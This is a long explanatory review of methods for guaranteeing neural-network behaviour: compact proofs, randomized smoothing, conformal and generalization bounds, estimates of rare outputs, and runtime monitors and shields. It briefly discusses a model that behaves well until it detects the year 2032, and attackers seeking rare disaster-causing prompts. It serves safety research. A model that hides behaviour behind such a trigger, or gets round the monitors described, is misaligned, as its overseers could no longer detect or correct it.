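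So the program only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers. For example, 3 × 40², or 4,800, lists end in 12 and contain 40 exactly once as their largest number. The program checks only the 40 choices for the repeated number, and if all 40 pass, the property is proved for all 4,800 lists. The program also computes the tables only once, so each check takes a few operations instead of a full run of the network.

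### What a shorter proof costs

The researchers compared 102 strategies: brute force, the proof above, and 100 variants of a shorter kind of proof. The table shows five of the results, averaged over the 151 networks. "Cubic" and "quadratic" describe how the work grows with the number of different integers. The last column gives an estimate of how many quantities the explanation leaves open, which the program must fill in from the weights or by trying inputs.

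| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention table simplified | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, attention in quadratic time | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The advantage grows with longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

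The sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation. In one network that the researchers examined closely, attending to the largest number usually puts the right answer ahead by at least 7 points, while attending to a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43. An integer one below the largest gets almost a third as much attention, so it could add about 13 points to a wrong answer and reverse the result. An integer three below could add about 1.1 points, and one four below about 0.3. Once all the other numbers are a few steps below the largest, their exact values hardly matter, and the program can treat them together by assuming the worst of each. It counts lists with a close runner-up as failures, even though the network gets most of them right. For this network, that rule alone excludes about 6.9% of lists from the guarantee.

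The two simplified versions save no computation at this size, because they help only with larger vocabularies. With 50,000 possible tokens, a plausible vocabulary for a language model, there are 125 trillion combinations of three but only 2.5 billion pairs. The results for 64 integers still cast some doubt on the general idea. Nearly all of the saving came from splitting the network into its parts and ignoring position, which requires little insight, and the proofs that used more of the explanation gave much weaker guarantees.

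### Errors without structure

Gross and colleagues name "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle. An explanation never matches a trained network exactly, so the program has to bound the difference. If the difference has no pattern, the program cannot shorten the calculation.

Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 error terms, each of size 0.001. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1. A proof that uses only the size of each term has to allow for a total of 10, which is 100 times too large in the random case. If the next layer multiplies this bound by another that is also 100 times too large, the combined bound is 10,000 times too large.

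This happens with the attention table of a real network. The attention table is the product of four matrices, and its main pattern, that larger integers get higher scores, is on average about 620 times as strong as the next one. The simplified proofs handle the strongest patterns exactly and bound the rest. The table in this section lists the bounds, for one network, on how far two entries in the same row of this remainder can differ. To show how much each bound weakens the proof, the last column divides it by 1.24, the rise in attention score from one integer to the next.

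| How the program treats the remainder | Largest difference | Steps between integers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices (the true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply partway, then assume the worst | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the four largest stretching factors | 43 | 6 |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four overall sizes | 2,732 | 390 |

The true difference is too small to make the network confuse neighbouring integers. But with a bound of 14 steps, the program cannot rule out that a number 14 below the largest draws as much attention as the largest does. The last method is useless because the integers span only 63 steps. The matrices in the remainder look like random noise, and the researchers found no way to show that the errors don't line up without multiplying the matrices out.

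### Adding numbers on a circle

The transformers that find the largest number have no ReLU neurons, which are the main source of difficulty for ordinary verifiers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to transformers with a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. These transformers add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, much as a clock adds hours. Each has roughly 200,000 parameters, about 25 times as many as the earlier transformers.

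Other researchers had already found that such networks place each number at an angle on a circle. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at half the angle of a + b, and the ReLU layer doubles that angle. Nobody had explained how it does so. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve.

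This explanation makes the error easy to bound. The curve's slope with respect to φ is always between −2 and 2, so a rectangle that extends a distance h to each side of its neuron is off by at most 2h². Adding up these bounds takes one pass over the neurons and does not involve a, b or c, so the total applies to every sum.

For the four frequencies in the main network, the proved bound on the error was between 48% and 70% of the typical size of the integral, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%. The bound is much looser because it adds up the error of every rectangle, whereas in the network an excess in one place partly cancels a shortfall next to it. Yip and colleagues do not know how to calculate that cancellation efficiently. Their bound also covers only what this layer computes, not how many sums the network gets right. Testing all 3,481 sums takes seconds and shows that the networks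 get every one right.

Their result also matters for applying the method to larger models. Interpretability researchers have had considerable success finding features, which are patterns of activity in a network that correspond to something recognisable. Features describe a layer's input and output. A compact proof also needs a short account of how the layer computes its output from its input, and Yip and colleagues say that finding such accounts for nonlinear layers is an open problem.

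### Proofs as a test of explanations

Even where brute force is feasible, a compact proof can show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the network does. People are easily convinced by explanations that are incomplete or wrong. If an explanation is correct and captures most of what matters, it should let a program prove a good bound with less computation. Proof length can therefore be used to measure how well we understand the network, provided we also consider how tight the bound is.

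Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used this test to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, who had published different explanations of how the same kind of network works. These networks learn to combine rearrangements. Given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, the network has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

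Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. In their account, the score of an answer z for inputs x and y depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x. An idealised network that follows this rule exactly has the same margin between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so a program can compute the margin once. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right for every pair where this difference is too small to close the margin.

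This proof ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not use the two earlier explanations alone to prove any useful bound faster than brute force. This supports the new explanation but does not refute the old ones, because somebody else might find a better proof from the same ideas. The networks with weaker bounds are similarly ambiguous, since they may work differently or the proof may be too loose.

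Ratings of explanations can also mislead when the proofs being compared differ in length. Across all of Gross and colleagues' strategies, more understanding went with worse bounds, because a shorter description of a network omits more detail. Among proofs of the same type, the relationship was reversed, and bounds were tighter when the network's attention table was closer to a single pattern, as the explanation assumed. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity. They judged compact proofs promising because these take many of the criteria into account, though Jaburi's judgment is not independent, since he also worked on the proofs about rearrangements.

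### Can the approach leave the laboratory?

These are all toy tasks, with few enough inputs to list and a short formula for the right answer, so "accuracy" has an exact meaning. For most of what a language model does, nobody can write such a specification, and explaining how the model works would not provide one. Gross and colleagues reply that verification projects take a lot of work to start, so they chose the simplest setting for testing whether one can reason about a network's behaviour more efficiently than by brute force. Their experiments show that this is possible, but give little indication of how proof length would grow with the number of layers, because every network in these studies has only one.

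The work also requires a lot of skilled labour. People had to interpret the networks, invent the approximations and prove that each is valid. But much of this effort went into making the bounds as tight as possible, and the same strategies worked on all 151 networks and on 604 more that the researchers trained on longer lists or a larger range of numbers. A new task or architecture still needs new theorems, though automation might reduce the work involved.

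Gross and colleagues concede that extending the approach to larger models depends on whether interpretability will scale, which they call an open question. They argue that difficulties with the proofs come from difficulties in understanding networks. This argument is persuasive for V, the table that copies numbers to the output. They could not bound its effect with little computation, apparently because they do not understand how the network builds it from smaller matrices, and a better explanation might help.

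The argument is weaker for noise. Better tools may show that some of what now looks random has structure, but training starts from random weights, and some of that randomness may remain in the finished network without having any function. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors fail to build up across layers. In such cases, more interpretability research would not shorten the proof. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behavior, which would not be proofs.

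## Replacing certainty with a probability

An engineer who accepts a probability instead of a proof can make claims about networks far too large for today's verifiers. Supporters of this approach think a weaker claim about the network people want to use is more useful than a proof nobody can produce. *Science of Safe AI* calls probabilistic and statistical verification "more natural", given how uncertain the models themselves are, but notes that these methods give only probabilistic guarantees.

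A guarantee can use probability in two ways. It can describe the inputs, as in "the network breaks the rule on at most one in a million inputs drawn in this way". It can also describe the method, as in "the test behind this claim gives a wrong result one time in a thousand". Many guarantees involve both. Researchers obtain these guarantees by running the network on random inputs or by calculating from its weights.

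### A classifier that votes over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives a robustness guarantee without any analysis of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to every pixel value, runs f on many such copies, and returns the class that comes up most often. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If f assigns class A to noisy copies of x with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then g returns A for every image within a Euclidean distance of

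R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

The proof looks for the worst f that fits the known facts. Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and f now has to classify images from the shifted cloud. We know only that the images f assigns to A have probability p in the first cloud, so we need the set of images with that property that has the lowest probability in the second. For any image, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

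exp((td − d²/2)/σ²),

where t is how far the image lies from x in the direction of the attack. This ratio grows with t, so the worst set consists of the images with the smallest t, namely all those with t ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p). The second cloud is centred on t = d, which gives this set a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

That is more than one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so A still wins the vote.

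If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, with pixel values from 0 to 1, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is 1.16. An attack of length 1 leaves class A with at least 63% of the votes, and an attack of length 1.16 could bring it down to 50%. The argument depends on f only through p, so f can have any size and architecture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from p alone, because a classifier with the flat boundary in the proof would fail just beyond R.

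Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculated a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If 99,000 of the copies come out as class A, the limit is about 0.989 and the radius shrinks only from 1.16 to 1.14. But even if all 100,000 agree, the limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, so this many samples cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ.

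The table compares their results on ImageNet with those of LipNeXt, the network with a built-in Lipschitz bound from the section on training.

| Classifier | Euclidean radius | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothed, σ = 1 | 3 | 44% | 12% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

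In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify a far larger share of images at radius 1 than LipNeXt did seven years later, though they tested only 500 images. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the certified share at radius 0.5 to 71% by placing a publicly available diffusion model, which removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier.

The drawback of smoothing is that it takes more computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time to certify one ImageNet image, whereas LipNeXt needs a single run of the network. A plain prediction from 100 noisy copies took only 0.15 seconds, but with so few votes g gave no answer on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. The certificate also applies only to g, so a company that certifies g but deploys f has no guarantee.

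The more serious weakness, which LipNeXt shares, is that a Euclidean radius allows only tiny changes when every pixel value changes at once. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, and changing them all by the same amount moves the picture by 388 times that amount, 388 being the square root of 150,528. The radius of 1.16 from the example therefore allows only 0.76/255 per value. Covering changes of 8/255 would take a radius of 12.2. With p at 0.99, that requires noise with a standard deviation of 5.2, about five times the difference between black and white, which would leave nothing in the picture that a classifier could recognise.

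Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Doubling the resolution in both directions allows about twice the σ, because averaging four neighbouring pixels halves the noise. But the square root of the number of values also doubles, so the permitted change per pixel stays the same. Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem either. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes by changing the noise, as well as a line of negative results. In one of these, Aounon Kumar and colleagues showed in 2020 that for a broad class of noise distributions with a fixed σ, the largest change per pixel that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pixels.

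### From test runs to the next run

Smoothing certifies little besides robustness. Conformal prediction is more general because it uses a set of test runs to make a statement about the next one. NNV used it at VNN-COMP 2025 alongside its ordinary proofs. In an account that Kaulen and colleagues reprint, NNV's developers say that conformal prediction scales better to large networks and inputs but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

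A conformal method draws n inputs at random and gives each a score, such as the distance between the network's output and some reference output. It then picks an error rate ε and sorts the scores. Let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For a new input,

P(new score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − ε.

The guarantee assumes that the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it is among the k lowest with probability at least k/(n + 1). With 999 test inputs and ε = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest score. If every output within a distance q of the reference obeys the rule, the output for a new input will obey it with probability at least 99%.

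The proof only involves counting places in a ranking, so it holds for any network. It doesn't apply when the new input comes from a different source than the test inputs. The 99% is also an average over possible test sets, so an unlucky draw of 999 inputs can produce a q that is too small. Even with a lucky draw, a conformal verdict that a VNN-COMP rule holds can be wrong, because the rule covers every input in a set and the remaining 1% may contain a counterexample.

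### Bounds on a language model's average error

The training data can serve as the sample too, but then the network has already adapted to it and may do worse on anything new. Generalization bounds limit how much worse. The simplest kind assumes n independent training examples and an error between 0 and B on each. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true average error ≤ average training error + B √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

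where b is the number of bits it takes to write the model down. A model chosen in advance would rarely look much better on n examples than it really is. Training chooses among many models, and the term b ln 2 allows for that choice, since b bits can describe at most 2ᵇ of them.

For large networks, this bound was long vacuous, meaning it allowed an error no better than guessing. In 2024, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, by Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues, obtained non-vacuous bounds by compressing models of up to nearly a billion parameters to make b small enough. A second paper that year obtained bounds for a model with 70 billion parameters by treating each token (a word or part of a word) as an example instead of each document, which makes n much larger.

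*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi and colleagues, 2025) claims that the bounds get tighter as models grow. The simple formula shows part of the reason. Developers who want the best model for a fixed amount of computation use roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes four bits, b is a fifth of n and the gap is about 0.26B at every size. If two bits are enough, the gap falls to 0.19B, and Finzi and colleagues found that rounding parameters to a given number of bits does less harm to larger models. A more refined version of the bound also uses the fact that larger models' error varies less from token to token.

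These results make it hard to argue that language models merely memorise their training text. But they limit only the average error in predicting text from the same source, and nearly all of that text is harmless. They do not cover the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or users' prompts. If we could count dangerous answers in the same way, scoring 1 for a dangerous answer and 0 for any other, a gap of 0.19 would allow up to 19% of answers to be dangerous even if none had occurred in training.

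### Where sampling stops

Direct testing gives much better limits on failure rates, and for a network that never fails in the tests the calculation is short. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this equal to 0.05. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, the limit is about

3/n.

If none of the 1.5 million simulated encounters in the older certification of the collision-avoidance logic had ended badly, they would show that the failure rate is at most two in a million. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials, which would take 35 days at a thousand trials a second or 95 years at one a second. A single failure raises the number needed to about 4.7 billion, and the trials have to start over after any change to the network.

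The other sampling methods have the same limit. A conformal guarantee at error rate ε needs at least 1/ε − 1 test inputs, because q would otherwise have to be larger than the largest score. An error rate of one in a billion therefore requires almost a billion test inputs.

Even very small failure rates matter for systems in heavy use. A model that answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in a billion fails about once a day. Small failure rates also matter because failures that are rare in tests can become common when conditions change, as Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). His example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of ordinary tests before then would reveal the problem, so he argues for methods that examine the network's internals.

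### Presuming independence until someone objects

ARC wants to estimate such probabilities from the weights. The basic step is a common one: if we know the probability of each of two events and nothing about how they are related, we multiply to estimate the probability that both happen. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked for a general procedure that would treat quantities as independent by default and revise its estimate whenever someone points out a connection.

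The small network z = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) illustrates this, with x drawn evenly between −1 and 1. The first neuron is on for 75% of inputs and the second for 50%. Under the presumption of independence, the estimated probability that both are on is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%. But both neurons receive the same x, so the first is on whenever the second is. Taking this into account raises the estimate to 50%, which is correct. The first estimate was wrong even though its reasoning contained no error. A sound bound is different because new information can tighten it but never show that it was false.

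Giving up soundness can greatly reduce the computation needed. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 progress post from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical detector that raises an alarm only when three conditions hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of an alarm. Estimating that probability by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. The presumption of independence also helps with the structureless noise that undermined the compact proofs, because it lets us assume that unrelated errors largely cancel.

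ARC needed some way to tell a good estimator from a bad one, and chose sampling as the standard. Its "matching sampling principle" says that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every network a short explanation, such that the estimator with the explanation

- takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs, up to a constant factor;
- has an average squared error no larger than sampling would have with that many inputs;
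- works by deduction from the network's structure and does not extrapolate from examples.

The last condition has no exact definition, but ARC gives an example. Suppose an estimator checks 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs, the output is 1 for all of them, and its only argument implies an average of 0. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A deductive method should estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it has no argument that the unchecked inputs resemble the checked ones. The first version of the principle had a loophole because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring good estimates for a range of related questions, chosen at random.

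The explanation may be as large as the network and make no sense to people. ARC hopes to build it step by step during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC does not require the estimator to check the explanation, so a wrong explanation could produce a wrong estimate, whereas in a compact proof it could only weaken the guarantee.

The programme rests on the belief that a striking regularity always has a reason. Neyman turned this into a mathematical conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits, and whether any input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and each has one chance in 2ⁿ of giving such an output if the circuit behaves randomly, so about 2ⁿ of them should. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did. Neyman conjectured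 that there is a fast checking algorithm that accepts every circuit for which none does, when given a suitable short argument, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever argument it is given.

The checker may therefore accept a few circuits that lack the property, so the conjecture is weaker than a claim that short proofs exist. The conjecture is still unproven. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, also lists a critique by David Matolcsi called *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. If some regularities have no short explanation, an estimator of this kind will miss some behaviour that sampling would have found.

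### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem experimentally. The task was to estimate the probability that, on a random input, a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of Spanish words, and drew each token independently.

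The researchers first ran each model on 2³² inputs of each kind, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for the effect of the search. Suppose these inputs make up a millionth of the original distribution, and the search raises their share to 10% without changing their relative frequencies. Each hit then counts as 1/100,000 of a hit, so ten hits in 100 tries give an estimate of one in a million. The first method changes the frequency of each input token separately. The second replaces one input token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens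 that matter only together.

The other two methods use activations, the numbers the model computes internally. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would close. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), applies the presumption of independence. It splits the activation vector just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and combines the a from each run with the b from every other run. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and QLD counts how many of them would produce the token. Sorting the a values makes the count fast.

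Importance sampling gave the best estimates, QLD came next, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. The results were a setback for the approach that ARC favours, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because importance sampling relies on a search, which can fail completely. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, no feasible search will find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

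Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same three models and found a problem in the scoring. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returns for the rarest tokens because its search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application.

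Parulekar and Liu used a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and can treat overestimates and underestimates about equally. They also tried a new method, which splits one very rare event into a chain of common ones. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the token, copies the survivors, moves the copies a little at random, and repeats. If half survive each round, 30 rounds reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion. With roughly equal penalties, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did best when the penalty was heavier for underestimates, because it tends to overestimate.

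Underestimates are the dangerous errors for safety, and some of the new method's estimates were far too low, most visibly for hexadecimal inputs. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to the distribution the method assumes for the activations, which does not match the real one in the tails. The ground-truth probabilities are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 2³² runs.

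All these results concern a single token and random strings of text. Parulekar and Liu describe two efforts that come closer to real use, though both still depend on samples. Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to predict how often a rare behaviour will appear in deployment. Angell and colleagues (2026) steer a model's activations to make harmful answers common, sample those answers, and reweight them to estimate how often the unmodified model would give them.

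### Estimates without any samples

The strongest result for ARC's own approach concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of feed-forward networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs without running the networks.

If a neuron's weighted sum x follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the average of ReLU(x) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average to within about 0.001 by sampling would take about 340,000 runs. In a wide network, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and because they are only weakly related, their sum is again nearly Gaussian. The algorithm therefore passes averages and correlations from layer to layer, and corrects them with higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian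 one.

For networks of width n and fixed depth, the researchers proved that a version of this algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, if the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs, which are not polynomials. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that tracks the most terms did worse than sampling.

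The advantage was greatest for rare events. With the compute needed for 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%. Sampling with the same compute is worse than guessing zero for probabilities well below one in 5,695. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling, which ARC attributes to unoptimised code.

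*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that training can break the method's assumption, because particular high-order terms that the algorithm ignores can become important. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The second step would be to update the explanation after every training step so that it identifies the terms that matter, which ARC expects to be much harder. By the end of 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. In 2026, it opened a public contest on AIcrowd for estimation algorithms.

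### Shifted inputs and deliberate attacks

Critics of probabilistic guarantees object first that an estimate is not sound. This objection is weaker for smoothing and conformal prediction, because both have a known chance of error that more samples can reduce. ARC's estimates have no such known chance of error. The theorem about random networks limits the average error over all possible weights, but it doesn't limit the error on the particular network a developer has. The developer could compare the estimator with sampling on events that happen once in 10,000 runs, and trust it on rarer events if it does well. But the hexadecimal inputs show that an estimator can fail on extremely rare events for reasons that more common ones don't reveal.

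The second objection is that inputs in use differ from inputs in tests. A very small failure probability gives some protection against this. If no input is more than r times as likely in use as in the test distribution, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in the test. If r is a thousand, a rate of one in a trillion in the test means at most one in a billion in use. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every input that might occur some probability. The bound is a good reason to estimate failure rates far too low to measure by sampling, but r is hard to know and may be huge.

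Deliberate attacks are the hardest case, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. The models in the experiments have about 5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token prompts. If all are equally likely and exactly one causes a disaster, the failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴, but an attacker needs only that one prompt. A probability estimate could rule out that prompt only if it were accurate enough to amount to a proof about every prompt. This objection does not apply to smoothing, because its certificate covers every change within the radius, including the worst.

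ARC's reply is to use the estimate during training. Developers would search for the kinds of input that make a catastrophe most likely and train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe on them. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues showed that training on such estimates is possible on a very small scale by teaching a random network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. If this worked for large models, they could learn to avoid failures that had never occurred in a test. But training to lower an estimate also rewards any change that makes the estimate wrongly low, so the estimator would have to remain accurate even on networks that training has pushed towards the cases it handles badly.

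## Guaranteeing the output or the surrounding system instead of the network

Developers can also leave the network unverified and prove something about a smaller component that keeps the network's bad outputs from causing harm. The proof then doesn't get harder as the network grows. The guarantee also holds if an attacker finds a rare bad input, because the component blocks a bad output whatever input produced it. The component can be a backup controller, a checker for individual answers, or a program that replaces the network.

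### A monitor and a backup brake

The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. An untrusted controller with good performance normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, safe controller when the system gets close to an unsafe state. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first wanted Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance.

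Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the safe controller can do only one thing, which is to brake at 5 m/s². A car with speed v and braking a needs v²/(2a) to stop, here 400/10, or 40 m. If 0.1 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes bite, the car covers another 2 m. The monitor therefore has to hand over control while the distance d to the obstacle still satisfies

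d ≥ 0.1v + v²/(2a) = 2 + 40 = 42 m.

This proof takes one line, and it is the same for a network with ten parameters or a trillion.

The calculation is correct only if its assumptions hold. If the network accelerates the car at 2 m/s² during the delay, the car reaches 20.2 m/s and needs 42.8 m to stop. If the car doesn't accelerate but a wet road halves its braking to 2.5 m/s², it needs 82 m, and a monitor that intervenes only at 42 m lets it hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. An engineer can prevent this by always assuming a wet road, but then the network has to give up control 82 m before every obstacle, even when the road is dry.

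*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off. A region of attraction is the set of states from which a controller brings the system back to its target. The untrusted controller can operate only inside the region that engineers have certified for the backup, so a cautious certificate keeps it from using much of its ability. Jäger and colleagues use several backups and compute the safe region for the current conditions while the system runs. In the car, that would mean 42 m on a dry road and 82 m on a wet one. In their tests on path following for mobile robots, the system stayed safe when they injected faults, and their method also kept a controller trained by imitation within safe limits.

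Developers like this arrangement because they can retrain the network without redoing the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) points out that learned components change too often to recertify the whole system each time. The draft also claims that nobody had stated exactly when the separation holds, and that a common way of certifying such monitors violates the conditions for it. In the car example, one reason for caution is that the monitor knows the distance only through a sensor. If the sensor can be off by 3 m, the threshold has to rise from 42 to 45 m.

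Runtime assurance is already used in aerospace, and *GURU* (2026) cites work on flight control and spacecraft. But the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing their joint standard for learned components in aviation.

The method needs a backup controller that can keep the system safe from any state in which it takes over. A car can stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup has to be able to fly. A backup cannot undo some actions, such as an AI agent publishing a password, so the monitor has to recognise the problem before the agent acts.

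Recognising danger can be as hard as the original task. If the car needs a neural network to detect the obstacle, the safety argument again depends on an unverified network. Engineers could add a second detector, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to design faults that learned components share. Two networks trained on the same pictures may miss the same pedestrian. Detectors that use different algorithms or sensors reduce this risk, but no one has proved that they never fail together.

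### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. As *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) explains, a shield monitors the agent's actions and corrects unsafe ones to enforce a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen.

Suppose the agent chooses an action for the car every 0.1 seconds, and the shield allows it only if the car could still stop in time afterwards. At 42.5 m and 20 m/s, keeping the speed constant would leave 40.5 m, and the car needs 40 m to stop, so the shield allows it. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would leave 40.49 m but raise the stopping distance to 40.8 m, so the shield blocks it. Below 42 m, the shield blocks constant speed too. The 42 m threshold is the same as before, with the time step in place of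 the delay, but the shield checks each action separately and doesn't have to take control away from the agent altogether. The agent can also train with the shield in place, so it doesn't have to crash to learn to avoid crashes.

Safety filters do something similar for continuous controllers. Like the output layers described earlier, they replace an unsafe command with a nearby safe one. Jäger and colleagues note that these filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the system runs and can make commands switch rapidly back and forth.

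To build a shield, a designer must first model the environment and calculate which states are dangerous. A formula is enough when the only variables are one distance and one speed, but with a dozen variables the number of states explodes, which is the same problem that limits trained safety certificates.

Other rules don't concern measurable states. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* describes a gate that can enforce an approval procedure for every change that AI agents propose to a company's cloud infrastructure. But whether a change is a mistake depends on what the company wanted, and that judgment remains probabilistic.

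### Answers that come with a proof

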